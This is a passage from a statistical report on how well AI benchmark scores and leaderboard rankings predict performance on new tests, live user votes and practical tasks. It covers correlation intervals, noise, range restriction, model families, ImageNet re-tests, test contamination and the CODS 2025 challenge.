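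For r = 0.8, atanh r is 1.10. With ten models, 1.96/√7 is 0.74, so the interval on the stretched scale runs from 0.36 to 1.84, which converts back to correlations from 0.34 to 0.95. In normally distributed data, a correlation of 0.34 means that the two evaluations order about 61% of model pairs the same way, and 0.95 means about 90%. The insurer therefore can't tell from ten models whether the benchmark is a little better than chance or an excellent guide.

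Spearman's correlation needs a wider interval than Pearson's. Bonett and Wright (2000), in *Sample Size Requirements for Estimating Pearson, Kendall and Spearman Correlations*, recommend multiplying the interval's half-width on the Fisher z scale, 1.96/√(n − 3), by √(1 + ρ²/2), which is 1.15 when ρ is 0.8.

| Number of models | Interval for a Pearson correlation of 0.8 | Interval for a Spearman correlation of 0.8 |
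|---|---|---|
| 6 | −0.03 to 0.98 | −0.20 to 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.34 to 0.95 | 0.24 to 0.96 |
| 30 | 0.62 to 0.90 | 0.58 to 0.91 |
| 100 | 0.72 to 0.86 | 0.70 to 0.87 |

For Kendall's correlation, the term after the ± becomes 1.96 × √(0.437/(n − 4)). A τ of 0.6 from ten models has a 95% interval from 0.16 to 0.84, which corresponds to between 58% and 92% of model pairs being in the same order in both rankings.

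Bonett and Wright also calculate how many observations a study needs. Estimating a correlation of about 0.8 with an interval only 0.2 wide requires 56 models for Pearson's and 72 for Spearman's. For a correlation of about 0.5, the numbers rise to 219 and 246. Few comparisons between a benchmark and a live evaluation include close to that many models.

With very few models, even the interval is only approximate. Bonett and Wright cite advice to use Fisher's formula for Pearson's correlation only with 25 or more observations, and their simulations of the Spearman interval start at 20 observations. The Pearson interval also assumes the two sets of scores jointly follow a normal distribution, and outliers can make it badly misleading. In Example B, where r is 0.995, Fisher's formula gives an interval from 0.95 to 1.00, but the correlation without the outlier was −0.30.

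These intervals make some published contrasts look weaker. Project MPG has a rank correlation of 0.69 with Chatbot Arena, probably from 13 models, which gives an interval of about 0.16 to 0.91. MMLU has a correlation of 0.85, probably from 12 models, which gives an interval of about 0.46 to 0.97. The intervals overlap, but this doesn't prove that the correlations are equal, especially since both are with Chatbot Arena. A better check is to resample the models many times, compute both correlations for each resample, and see how much the difference between them varies.

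### A published case with eight models

*The Metacognitive Probe* (Oliveira, 2026) describes a test of whether language models' stated confidence matches their accuracy. For eight models, Oliveira compared average scores on four of the test's five tasks with published MMLU scores. The Spearman correlation was 0.64, with a 95% interval from −0.11 to 0.93. Because that range runs from almost no relationship with MMLU to nearly the same ranking, Oliveira makes no claim about how the overall score relates to other benchmarks. The published interval uses Fisher's formula without the Spearman adjustment, which would widen it to about −0.20 to 0.94.

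The same paper shows how estimated scores can make an interval misleadingly convincing. Some of the eight models had no published scores on four other benchmarks, so Oliveira filled the gaps with estimates based on sibling models or models of a similar class. Half the scores for TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, were estimated. It produced the strongest result of the five benchmarks, a correlation of 0.93 with an interval from 0.65 to 0.99. The interval doesn't account for the estimation, because Fisher's formula treats estimated scores as measured ones. Oliveira rejects the result as evidence because estimates based on a model's general standing tend to make any two tests agree.

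### Noise in the scores

A model's score depends partly on luck: which questions the test included, which users happened to vote, or how the model's randomly sampled answers turned out. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores between models that would recur if the evaluation were repeated. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman, after whom the rank correlation is named, worked out how unreliable scores affect a correlation. *A standard for test reliability in group research* gives his formula, which in words is:

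observed r = true r × √(reliability of one evaluation × reliability of the other)

Suppose the true correlation between a benchmark and live performance is 0.9. The benchmark has thousands of questions and a reliability of 0.8, while the live evaluation is short and has a reliability of only 0.3. The observed correlation will be about 0.9 × √(0.8 × 0.3) = 0.44. Most of that drop comes from noise in the live evaluation, but a reader might wrongly conclude that the benchmark is a poor guide to live performance.

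The formula follows from the definition of Pearson's r. If the errors in the two evaluations are unrelated, they raise some products in the numerator and lower others, so they cancel on average, but they increase the denominator by adding to the spread of both sets of scores. *Accounting for Experimental Noise Reveals That mRNA Levels, Amplified by Post-Transcriptional Processes*, a study of yeast genes with the same problem, gives this derivation.

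Adding models does not remove the bias. With 100 models, an observed correlation of 0.44 has an interval from 0.27 to 0.59, which excludes the true value of 0.9. *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks* (Rouder, Kumar and Haaf, 2023) makes the same point about psychological experiments. There, the number of people determines the random error in a correlation and the number of trials per person determines the bias, so a study with many people and few trials gives a precise but biased estimate. In one of its examples, with 200 people and a typical amount of noise, a true correlation of 0.78 appears as 0.33.

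The formula also limits how high a correlation we can expect to observe. If a benchmark has a reliability of 0.8 and the reference has a reliability of 0.3, even a perfect true correlation would appear as only 0.49 on average. It is therefore unfair to criticise a benchmark for failing to reach a correlation of 0.8 with such an unreliable reference. Returns from a month of trading, for example, may be mostly noise.

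All this assumes that the errors in the two evaluations are independent. If the same AI judge marks both and is biased toward one model's style, that model's score will be too high on both. Shared errors like this can inflate the observed correlation.

### Measuring reliability

The most direct way to estimate reliability is to run the evaluation twice and correlate the two sets of scores across models. The second run has to sample again whatever could have turned out differently, including the questions if the aim is to predict performance on new tasks. In Oliveira's study, the models that give the same answer every time scored identically on repeated runs, a correlation of 1.00. Oliveira describes this as stability of the code, because the runs used the same questions. A test with a single question would also have a perfect repeat correlation for such models, but a different question might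 rank them quite differently.

When a second run is too expensive, researchers can split one evaluation into two random halves, score every model on each half and correlate the results. Half a test is noisier than a whole one, so they then adjust the figure with the Spearman–Brown formula, which *Typology of Deflation-Corrected Estimators of Reliability* traces to a doctoral thesis that Brown wrote before 1910:

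reliability of the whole test = 2 × half-test correlation / (1 + half-test correlation)

If the halves correlate at 0.6, the reliability of the whole is 1.2/1.6 = 0.75. The halves must differ in the source of variation being tested. Splitting one month of votes at random shows how much the results depend on which votes were collected, but not how much they depend on what users asked about that month, since both halves come from the same month.

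*Benchmark²* (Qian, Huang and colleagues, 2026) resampled the questions in 15 benchmarks of mathematics, reasoning and knowledge 100 times and ranked the models each time. For the full benchmarks, the average Kendall correlation between two such rankings was 0.59, so about one pair of models in five would change order if the questions were drawn again from the same pool. A live evaluation is unlikely to agree with a benchmark more closely than these rankings agree with each other.

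If the two reliabilities are known, dividing the observed 0.44 by √(0.8 × 0.3) recovers the true correlation of 0.9. In practice, the reliabilities are estimates too, often from the same few models. With ten models, a live reliability estimated at 0.3 has a 95% interval from about −0.41 to 0.78. If the live reliability were 0.78, the corrected correlation would be 0.56. If it were 0.15, the corrected correlation would be 1.27, which is impossible, and at zero or below the correction can't be computed. Rouder and colleagues found the same instability in simulations with a true correlation of 0.80. The corrected values ranged from 0.38 to 1.72, and about one in ten was above 1.

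Hierarchical models, which estimate the noise and the correlation together, reduced the bias but still gave very imprecise estimates. Their main advantage is that they show how uncertain those estimates are. A benchmark study with a noisy reference should report the observed correlation and the reliability of both measures, and treat any corrected correlation as a rough indication.

Collecting more live data is a better remedy. By the general form of the Spearman–Brown formula, an evaluation with a reliability of 0.3 has to be about nine times as long to reach 0.8. The observed correlation in the example would then rise from 0.44 to 0.72 without any arithmetical correction. An easier check is to shorten the evaluation. *A measure of reliability convergence to select and optimize cognitive tasks* did this with data from tests taken by people, drawing subsets 1,000 times at each of several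 levels of reliability. The observed correlations tended to be too low when reliability was low. If a benchmark's correlation with user votes still rises as more votes come in, noise is still lowering it.

### Range restriction

A correlation also depends on how different the models are. Range restriction is the fall in a correlation when only models of similar strength are compared. If r is the correlation across a wide range of models and u is the spread of benchmark scores in the narrower group as a share of the original spread, then

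r in the narrow group = ur / √(1 − r² + u²r²)

With r = 0.9 and u = 0.3, this is 0.27/0.513, or 0.53.

Suppose scores on the benchmark and on the insurer's letters both have a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 20 points across all the models on the market. With a correlation of 0.9, the best straight line predicts 0.9 points more on the letters for each extra point on the benchmark, and the models' letter scores scatter around the line with a standard deviation of 8.7 points. The insurer then considers only good models, whose benchmark scores have a standard deviation of 6 points. The letter scores predicted by the line now have a standard deviation of only 5.4 points, but the scatter around it is still 8.7. The correlation is therefore lower because the models differ less, even though the benchmark is as accurate as before.

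Psychologists know the problem from entrance exams, because universities see later grades only for the applicants they admit. According to *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test*, Cyril Burt called it a "time-honoured fallacy" to judge an exam by how well it predicts the order of merit among the students it has already selected. The correlation among those students can be weak even if the exam did a good job of screening out applicants who would have failed.

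Pfaffel, Kollmayer and colleagues (2016), in *A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions*, give the psychologist Thorndike's formula for estimating the wide correlation from the narrow one. With k as the wide spread divided by the narrow spread, it is

r across the wide range = kr / √(1 + r²(k² − 1))

where r is now the correlation in the narrow group. Applied to 0.53 with k = 3.33, it gives back 0.9. It assumes that the relationship is a straight line and that the scatter around the line is the same everywhere. A saturated benchmark violates the first assumption, so the correction is least trustworthy for the top models, where people would most like to use it.

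The formula also assumes that selection was based on the benchmark score itself, which Pfaffel and colleagues call direct range restriction. In indirect restriction, selection is based on something else, such as an applicant's interview. AI comparisons often involve indirect restriction. A live leaderboard may include only the models that companies chose to enter, for reasons that could include price, publicity and private test results. Thorndike had another formula for such cases, but it requires data on the basis for selection, which outsiders rarely have.

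Whether to correct the correlation depends on the decision. Correction makes sense for someone screening every model on the market, because they need the correlation across that whole range. An insurer choosing among five leading models needs the correlation among leading models, and correcting it from 0.53 to 0.9 would make the insurer overconfident.

Restricting the range of models also lowers reliability, which is the share of variation in scores that comes from true differences in ability. If a test with a reliability of 0.8 is used on a group of models whose true abilities have only 30% of the original standard deviation, the errors stay the same size but reliability falls to about 0.26. A benchmark's reliability across models of all sizes is therefore weak evidence that it can separate this month's best three.

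### Related models

The confidence intervals above assume that each model provides independent evidence. But many models are variants of the same base model, such as a chat version, a coding version and a smaller version trained on the larger one's answers. These variants share training data and tend to have the same strengths and weaknesses. If one does better on letters than its benchmark score suggests, the others probably will too.

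Suppose a comparison has twelve models in four families of three, and r is 0.8. Fisher's formula with n = 12 gives an interval from 0.42 to 0.94. If the models within each family were nearly identical, there would effectively be only four data points, and the interval would run from −0.70 to nearly 1. The right interval is somewhere between these two, depending on how alike the variants are. Oliveira estimates that the eight models in the Metacognitive Probe represent only about five separate lines of development. With n = 5, the published interval of −0.11 to 0.93 would widen to about −0.55 to 0.97.

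Resampling whole families is one way to deal with this. The researcher draws four families at random from the original four, allowing repeats, and includes every model in each family drawn (twice if the family was drawn twice). The researcher computes the correlation, repeats the procedure several thousand times and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. Because models from the same family are always included or left out together, the interval reflects how much the correlation depends on particular families. Drawing the twelve models individually would break up the families and usually make the interval too narrow.

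Four families are too few for resampling with replacement to work well, since only 35 different combinations can be drawn. Leaving out one family at a time and reporting each correlation is then more informative. A drop from 0.8 to 0.3 when one company's models are removed, for example, would show that the correlation depends heavily on those models.

The number of model families also depends on how a family is defined. Qian and colleagues tested 11 models and describe them as four distinct lineages: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen. The last group is Qwen models that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained further on output from its own R1 model. Nine of the 11 models are therefore derived from Alibaba's Qwen, and a stricter count gives two lineages. The models also range from 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so part of the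 agreement between benchmarks reflects that large models beat small ones.

### BenchBench

The largest study of how these choices affect comparisons between benchmarks is BenchBench, by Perlitz and colleagues at IBM and MIT, released in 2024 and later listed at the 2025 NeurIPS conference as *Benchmark Agreement Testing Done Right*. They collected published results up to January 2024 for more than 40 benchmarks and over 200 models. The benchmarks include exam-style tests such as MMLU, coding and mathematics tests, AI-judged tests such as MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, and Chatbot Arena's live votes. They compared two benchmarks only if at least five models had results on both.

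One study repeatedly drew random sets of models and recomputed the Kendall correlation for each pair of benchmarks. For the smallest sets, the standard deviation of the correlations approached 0.25, so two researchers comparing the same two benchmarks could easily get 0.4 and 0.8 by picking different models. The correlation between Chatbot Arena and MT-Bench ranged from about 0.65 to 0.99, depending on the models included.

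Perlitz and colleagues also compared random sets of models with sets of neighbours in the ranking, such as the models in places 3 to 7. Neighbours gave lower correlations, and the gap was wider for smaller sets, as expected from range restriction. Correlations were just under 0.5 among the weakest models, below 0.2 in the middle of the ranking and around 0.3 at the top. A τ of 0.3 means that two benchmarks put 65% of model pairs in the same order. The weakest models had more widely spread scores, which probably explains part of their better agreement. The top three models were almost never in the same order on different benchmarks.

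The choice of reference benchmark also made a large difference. AlpacaEval had a Kendall correlation of 0.82 with Chatbot Arena but 0.57 with MT-Bench, although all three are supposed to measure similar abilities. The Open LLM Leaderboard, a ranking by the AI company Hugging Face, had a correlation of 0.81 with MMLU and 0.36 with Chatbot Arena. Each figure came from 20 randomly chosen models, so some of the differences are due to chance. Bonett and Wright's formula gives a confidence interval of about 0.05 to 0.60 for the 0.36 and about 0.67 to 0.90 for the 0.81, so chance alone is unlikely to explain that gap. Part of the 0.81 comes from correlating MMLU with itself, because MMLU was one of the tests that made up the Open LLM Leaderboard.

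Perlitz and colleagues make four main recommendations:

- Combine all suitable benchmarks into one reference, by averaging each model's win rate (how often it beats other models) across them.
- Use at least ten models, preferably more, and choose them at random from the whole range of sizes, designs and training methods.
- Report the correlation at several levels of detail, for example for groups of 5, 10 and 20 neighbouring models.
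- Judge a correlation against those of other benchmarks on the same measure, not against a fixed threshold.

To test the advice, they measured how much the result of a comparison varied. When researchers made these choices arbitrarily, the standard deviation was 0.31. Using a combined reference reduced it to 0.23, and so did following their advice on the correlation measure. Selecting models better reduced it to 0.20, and doing all three reduced it to 0.10. They also released software that includes the benchmark data and carries out these steps, and a public ranking of benchmarks by agreement with a combined reference.

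The fall from 0.31 to 0.10 is large, and following the advice takes little effort because the data already exist. But the fall shows that researchers who follow the advice will get similar answers, not that the answers will be right. Averaging many benchmarks removes their individual quirks but leaves any fault they share. The minimum of ten models is also low, because a Pearson correlation of 0.8 from ten models has an interval from 0.34 to 0.95. Selecting models at random from the whole range gives a stable correlation for that range, which can be much higher than the correlation among the leading models. The advice to report several levels of detail is therefore essential for anyone choosing among good models.

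### Judging a benchmark by its peers

Perlitz and colleagues judge whether a new benchmark agrees with a reference by comparing its correlation to many other benchmarks' correlations with the same reference. The new benchmark agrees if its correlation is no more than one standard deviation below their average. This has an advantage over a fixed threshold of 0.8, because similar noise affects the other benchmarks' correlations, as does the same range restriction if the models are the same. When every benchmark has a low correlation with a noisy reference, an equally low correlation does not make a new benchmark unusually bad.

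The rule is weak because it judges benchmarks only relative to one another. If the correlations follow a normal distribution, about 84% of benchmarks will pass, however good or bad they are as a group. Suppose the average correlation with the reference in one field is 0.40 and the standard deviation is 0.05, so a benchmark with a correlation of 0.36 passes. In another field, the average is 0.90 and the standard deviation is 0.03, so a benchmark with a correlation of 0.86 fails, although it follows its reference far more closely.

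Benchmarks may also agree because they share a flaw. If ten benchmarks use AI judges that prefer long answers, they will agree with one another, and the combined reference will favour long-winded models too. A new benchmark whose scores didn't depend on length might predict customers' satisfaction better than any of the ten, but it would fail the test because it disagreed with them. Leaked questions could have the same effect if several benchmarks contained them.

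Qian and colleagues acknowledge that using benchmarks to judge benchmarks is circular. They add two measures that need no outside reference. One is how well a benchmark separates models, and the other is how rarely a small model answers a question correctly when a larger one from the same family gets it wrong. These measures help to find faulty questions, but they don't solve the problem, because a benchmark can separate models by rewarding the wrong thing, and the second measure assumes that the larger model should do better.

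Perlitz and colleagues warn that high agreement doesn't prove that two benchmarks measure the same thing, since strong models tend to be strong at many tasks. Low agreement may mean that a benchmark measures the wrong thing or that it is too noisy to agree with any other. They want future comparisons to measure reliability so that researchers can tell which is the case. Their rule can show whether a benchmark is unusual among its peers, but the insurer needs a reference from outside that group, such as a sample of its own letters that people have marked.

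## Do rankings survive a new test of the same task?

The mildest test of a benchmark's ranking is to rank the models again on new questions for the same task. Researchers have done this most thoroughly in image recognition, where scores fell sharply but the order of the models hardly changed. There is less evidence for language models, and leaked test questions are a problem for them that image models hardly had.

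### Rebuilding ImageNet and CIFAR-10

ImageNet requires a model to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, while CIFAR-10 uses tiny images and ten categories. By 2019, researchers had spent almost a decade improving models against the same test images, so high scores might partly have reflected adjustment to those images. To check this, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* They took 10,000 new images for ImageNet and 2,000 for CIFAR-10 from the same sources as the originals and repeated the original labelling procedures as closely as they could.

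Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. The best ImageNet model dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%. The new scores followed the old ones closely along straight lines:

ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × original accuracy − 72.7

Because both slopes are above 1, better models lost fewer points. By the ImageNet formula, models with original scores of 70% and 80% should score 57.5% and 68.6% on the new test, so a 10-point gap grows to about 11 points.

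The published ranks of 67 ImageNet models on the original and new tests have a Spearman correlation of 0.997, and no model moved more than five places. But the original scores range from 21% to 83%, so most pairs are easy to order. The top four models were within 0.4 points of each other on the original test. On the new test, five of their six pairs swapped order and the leader fell to third, though all four were within about 0.1 points of each other. In an unusually unstable part of the table, seven models with original scores between 73.3% and 74.1% have a Spearman correlation of 0.11 between the two tests.

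Every model that led another by more than about 0.8 points on the original test stayed ahead on the new one. This is more useful to a buyer than the 0.997 correlation because it gives the size of lead that held up.

### Why the scores fell but the order held

Recht and colleagues consider three explanations for the lower scores. The new images might be harder by chance, the models might be over-adjusted to the old images, or the new images might differ systematically from the old ones. Chance can't explain a drop of 11 points, because the margin of error with 10,000 images is about one point. Over-adjustment should have hurt later models most, since their designers had the most opportunity to learn from earlier results on the test, but the scores of the later and better models fell least. Over-adjustment may still have lowered every model's score by about the same amount.

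To label the images, paid workers looked at a grid of photographs and selected those that showed a given object, such as an English foxhound. Recht and colleagues made three test sets from the same pool of photographs. The sets differed in how often workers had selected their images.

| Average share of workers who selected an image | Average change in accuracy from the original test |
|---|---|
| 73% | −11.8 points |
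| 85% | −3.2 points |
| 93% | +2.1 points |

The researchers checked the labels in all three sets by hand, yet average accuracy differed by 14 points between the hardest and the easiest. On average, 71% of annotators had selected an original image as fitting its label. The first set came closest to that share, but accuracy on it still dropped sharply. In every set, the new scores were linearly related to the original ones. A small choice in the labelling procedure can therefore change accuracy greatly while leaving the ranking nearly intact.

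A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose each image has a difficulty, and difficulties follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Each AI model has a single skill level, s, and is more likely to be right the further its skill exceeds the image's difficulty. Its accuracy on the whole test is then

accuracy = Φ[(s − μ) / √(σ² + 1)]

where Φ converts a position on the normal curve into a share between 0 and 1. A new test may have a different μ and σ, but they are the same for every AI model. The one with more skill therefore always has the higher expected accuracy, however hard the images are.

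Recht and colleagues offer this as an illustration, not as the true explanation. It depends on the assumption that one number describes each model's skill. If one model is better at animals and another at tools, a new mix of images can change their order. Their order can also change if one model has already seen the test.

### Where the straight line breaks down

In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues looked for the same pattern in more than 3,000 trained models. They compared accuracy on images like those in the training data with accuracy on images from elsewhere, after stretching the scale near 0% and 100%. They report their results as R², the square of Pearson's correlation.

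| Original images | New images | R² | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | A rebuilt CIFAR-10 test | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| ImageNet | The test set from Recht and colleagues | 0.996 | 219 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018, worst region | 0.984 | 162 |
| Wildlife cameras | Cameras in new places, models first trained on ImageNet | 0.881 | 66 |
| Wildlife cameras | Cameras in new places, models trained from scratch | 0.536 | 63 |

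The satellite result is encouraging for predicting performance on later data. The last row corresponds to a Pearson correlation of 0.73, so a model chosen by its original score could much more easily disappoint on the new test. The wide range of models, from simple older methods to the best neural networks, also raises all these figures.

The relationship was much weaker for images of breast tissue. Models that identified tumours with 95% accuracy on slides from familiar hospitals scored from about 50% to 95% on slides from a new hospital. With only two possible answers, 50% is no better than guessing. Miller and colleagues attribute the shift between hospitals largely to differences in staining and imaging. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the variation.

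*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that when data is noisy and contains irrelevant features, models with higher accuracy on familiar data can do worse on new data. A model can raise its score on familiar data by relying on details that are useless or misleading elsewhere.

### Public and private leaderboards on Kaggle

Recht and colleagues could not fully separate over-adjustment from harder images, because they had to collect new images years after the originals. Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, offers another way to check for over-adjustment. Entrants see their scores on a public leaderboard throughout the competition and can keep changing their models to raise those scores. Kaggle holds back other test data for a private leaderboard, which decides the final ranking.

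Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared the public and final rankings of 120 Kaggle competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) reports that public and private scores generally move together, with exceptions such as a brain tumour competition in which the two sets of scores were on entirely different scales.

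A ranking can change even without over-adjustment if one of the tests is small. *MS MARCO* (2021) compares public and private results for systems that rank documents for search queries. The public test had 5,793 queries and the private one 45. The top public system's rank varied more when the researchers resampled the private queries, and other systems had a better expected rank. With more thorough relevance labels, the top public system came fifth or sixth. Over-adjustment and the small number of private queries may each explain part of that drop.

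Small leaderboard gains are also unreliable for people deciding how to build an entry. *Frame geometry, fascicle extrapolation and leaderboard overfitting in muscle ultrasound* (2026) examines one entry in a competition whose public test had 103 images. Large design decisions held up on the private test, but small ones did not. A public gain of 0.003 points had only about a 60% to 70% chance of reflecting a real improvement. Because the entrants kept changes that raised the public score, they were more likely to keep lucky results, and the gains they recorded were too high on average. Changes of more than about 0.01 points tended to hold up, though that threshold applies only to this entry and scoring rule.

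### Real-world image tasks

In most of these comparisons, the new test had the same categories as the old one. In *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023) instead took 19 models trained on ImageNet, trained them further on six practical tasks and tuned each one extensively. Across all 19, models with higher ImageNet accuracy generally did better on the new tasks, but the relationship nearly disappeared among those with at least 70% ImageNet accuracy.

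| Task | Pearson correlation with ImageNet accuracy | Extra points per extra ImageNet point |
|---|---|---|
| Animals in camera-trap photos | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Diabetic eye disease | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Proteins in human cells | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Melanoma | 0.44 | 0.05 |
| Cassava leaf disease | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Satellite images | 0.05 | 0.00 |

The correlations are imprecise. The highest, 0.44, would have a 95% interval from about −0.02 to 0.75 even if it were based on all 19 models. Including only good models also lowers a correlation, an effect called range restriction. But range restriction doesn't reduce the slope of a straight-line relationship, so it can't explain why ten extra points on ImageNet correspond to only a tenth of a point in detecting eye disease.

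Another explanation is that the models were already doing as well as anyone could on the new tasks. Fang and colleagues checked this for eye disease, using the public record of a Kaggle competition. The winning entry scored 0.936 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with doctors' ratings. After adding training data and making other improvements, Fang and colleagues got 0.896 with ResNet-50 and 0.890 with the larger ResNet-152, which scores about two points higher on ImageNet. So there was still room for improvement, but switching to the better ImageNet model didn't raise the score. Varying the colours and geometry of the training images raised it by about 0.03.

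Earlier research had found that models that did better on ImageNet also consistently did better on 12 other datasets. Fang and colleagues point out that all 12, like ImageNet, came from the web, while their own datasets came from scientific, medical and commercial work. So ImageNet's ranking may hold well for similar photographs but still be a poor guide to the best model for a clinic. The extra training also matters, because it can narrow the gap between weaker and stronger models.

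### How leaked questions can change the order

Many benchmarks have questions and answers that are freely available online, so a language model may have been trained on them and may reproduce an answer without being able to solve similar problems.

Leaked test questions can change a ranking when some models have memorised more of them than others. Suppose model A can answer 76% of a certain kind of question and model B can answer 64%, but B has also memorised 40% of the questions on a public test. B gets all of those right and 64% of the rest, for a score of 40% + 0.60 × 64% ≈ 78%. It therefore leads A by two points on the public test but would trail it by 12 on fresh questions. If both models had memorised the same 40%, A would score 86% and B 78%. Both scores would be too high, but A would still rank first.

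There is evidence that leakage is unequal. *LiveBench* (White, Dooley and colleagues, 2024) cites GSM1k, a handmade counterpart to GSM8K, a well-known set of school mathematics problems. The GSM1k results suggest that several models, though not all, had become over-adjusted to GSM8K. *LiveBench* also cites research, including work on the coding test LiveCodeBench, which found that models did much worse on programming-contest problems published after their training data ended. One of these studies found that models did better on older problems that appeared more often on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Since models have different cut-off dates, the same problem may be new to one model and familiar to another.

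Scores can fall on a new test without the original ranking being wrong, as the ImageNet results show. To check whether a ranking holds, researchers need to compare how the same models rank on old and new questions of equal difficulty.

### Refreshed tests for language models

LiveBench is a set of about 1,000 questions on mathematics, coding, reasoning, language, data analysis and following instructions. Its makers regularly replace some questions with new ones based on recent competitions, papers and news articles. After two updates, White and colleagues reported rank correlations above 0.997 between successive versions, while average scores fell by about 1.2% from the first version to the last. They conclude that the rankings stayed consistent as the test became harder.

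However, most of the questions were the same. The first update added 90 questions to bring the total to 1,000, and the second replaced 132. Even if the 90 added questions had ranked the models at random, with as much spread between models as the old questions, the old and new overall scores would have a Pearson correlation of about 0.995. For the second update, the figure would be 0.989. These calculations are rough because they weight every question equally, whereas LiveBench averages scores by task and category. But they show that a correlation above 0.997 is weak evidence about how the new questions rank models. Comparing scores on only the replaced questions and their replacements would be a much better test.

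Replacing the whole test avoids this overlap but can create another problem. In *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat On Evaluation?*, Liang, Yu and colleagues (2025) generate private tests from newly published scientific papers. Models put shuffled sentences in order, fill in missing sentences or choose the next sentence. Liang and colleagues compare the results with scores on public benchmarks, and treat a large relative gap as a sign of leaked questions or training aimed too narrowly at the public tests. The gaps were largest for Microsoft's Phi models and Alibaba's Qwen models, and several models changed rank.

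But arranging sentences is a different task from answering the questions in the public benchmarks, so a model may change rank because it is bad at the new format. Some of the scores suggest that this happened. On shuffled computer-science text, where guessing among four options would score about 25%, Qwen3-8B scored 31.0%, the larger Qwen3-14B 4.7%, and Phi-4-Reasoning 2.0%. Liang and colleagues limited answers to 50 tokens (roughly, pieces of words) and required an exact match, which could penalise a model that writes out its reasoning or phrases its choice differently. The study shows that rankings can change on unseen material, but not how much of the change comes from leaked questions.

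### The CODS 2025 competition

The industrial-maintenance competition mentioned earlier is a more recent test of how well public rankings predict rankings on hidden tasks. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 ASSETOPSBENCH Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026) describes it in full. All teams used the same language model, Llama 3 70B. In the planning track, they changed the prompts and code that turned a request into a series of steps. In the execution track, they changed how the agents carried out the steps. One task was to list the faults that a chiller's temperature sensors could detect.

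Of the 149 registered teams, 24 identified teams got a public score above zero and 11 completed both tracks. The public leaderboard used 11 tasks, which teams never saw, but they received scores and feedback after each attempt. The organisers then tested each team's best public entry in each track on 11 hidden tasks.

| | Planning | Execution |
|---|---|---|
| Teams | 20 | 13 |
| Different public scores | 8 | 5 |
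| Average public score | 54.03 | 54.55 |
| Average hidden score | 42.73 | 53.15 |
| Spearman correlation, public and hidden | 0.69 | −0.13 |

In the execution track, the average score barely fell, but individual teams' scores changed a lot. The public leader dropped from 72.73 to 45.45, and two teams rose from 45.45 to 63.64.

An appendix to the same paper gives a planning correlation of 0.62 with a p-value of 0.04, but not the number of teams. The correlation almost certainly covers only the 11 teams that completed both tracks, because its p-value would be about 0.004 with 20 teams and 0.04 with 11. The execution p-value of 0.71 also fits 11 teams better than the stated 13, which would give about 0.67. If the execution correlation does come from 11 teams, its 95% interval widens slightly, to about −0.68 to 0.51.

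With 13 teams, even an observed correlation of 0.5 between public execution scores and hidden performance would not have been significant. The non-significant correlation that Patel and colleagues found is therefore not evidence of a zero correlation, and it does not support their conclusion that public scores carry no signal about hidden performance.

The scores are also coarse. Each task is worth about 9 points, and the 13 execution teams had only five distinct public scores. For a team with a 50% chance of completing each task, the standard error of its score is √(0.5 × 0.5/11), or 15 points. That somewhat overstates the noise, because three of the public tasks were almost never completed and four of the hidden ones were never completed. That left eight public and seven hidden tasks to separate the teams, which is why the top public score was 72.73 and no hidden score could exceed 63.64.

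If the remaining tasks were equally difficult, a team with the average execution score on each test would have a standard error of about 11 points on the public test and 9 on the hidden one. The difference between its two scores would then have a standard error of about 14 points. The public leader's fall of 27 points is about 1.9 times that, and the two 18-point rises are about 1.3 times it. With 13 teams, it is unsurprising that the largest changes are this big.

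Choosing each team's best public entry adds another distortion. One team made 31 completed execution attempts and another made five. If the two were equally good and their scores varied only by luck, the best of 31 attempts would average about 0.9 standard deviations above the best of five. The hidden test would remove this advantage and change their order, even though neither team had changed.

Noise of this kind could hide a strong relationship. Suppose the true correlation between public and hidden performance is 0.8, but each set of scores has a reliability of only 0.3. The expected correlation would then be 0.24, and a sample of 13 teams would show a correlation of −0.13 or lower about one time in eight. Patel and colleagues do not report reliability, so these values are only illustrative. But they show why we can't tell from the result whether the ranking fails to transfer or whether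 it transfers and noise hides this.

The contrast with planning is slightly better evidence of a real problem in the execution track. Chance would produce a difference as large as that between 0.69 and −0.13 about 2% of the time, or about 10% of the time using the appendix's figures with 11 teams in each track. Both percentages are approximate because they assume the tracks are independent, but the tracks share teams.

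According to the full task list, the hidden tasks were mostly reworded requests about the same chillers as the public ones, although the main text describes them as coming from unseen types of equipment. One public task was to get information about Chiller 6, and its hidden counterpart was to get the same information about Chiller 3. If the execution ranking really does not hold up under such a small change, it would be of little use in another factory. Testing this would take many more tasks and teams. With 100 tasks, the standard error for scores near 50% would fall from 15 points to 5, but with 13 teams the interval around the correlation would still be wide.

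## Do static scores predict which models people prefer or work better with?

New benchmark questions are still test questions, whereas the insurer's staff will ask for letters in their own words and judge the drafts by whether they like and can use them. Most studies of this kind of performance ask people to vote between two models' answers, because votes are easy to collect. Far fewer measure whether people do a job better with a model's help.

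### How votes become a ranking

Ranking LMArena's models by the share of votes they win would be unfair to a model that mostly met strong opponents. LMArena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952 that gives each AI model a strength β:

chance that model i beats model j = e^βᵢ / (e^βᵢ + e^βⱼ)

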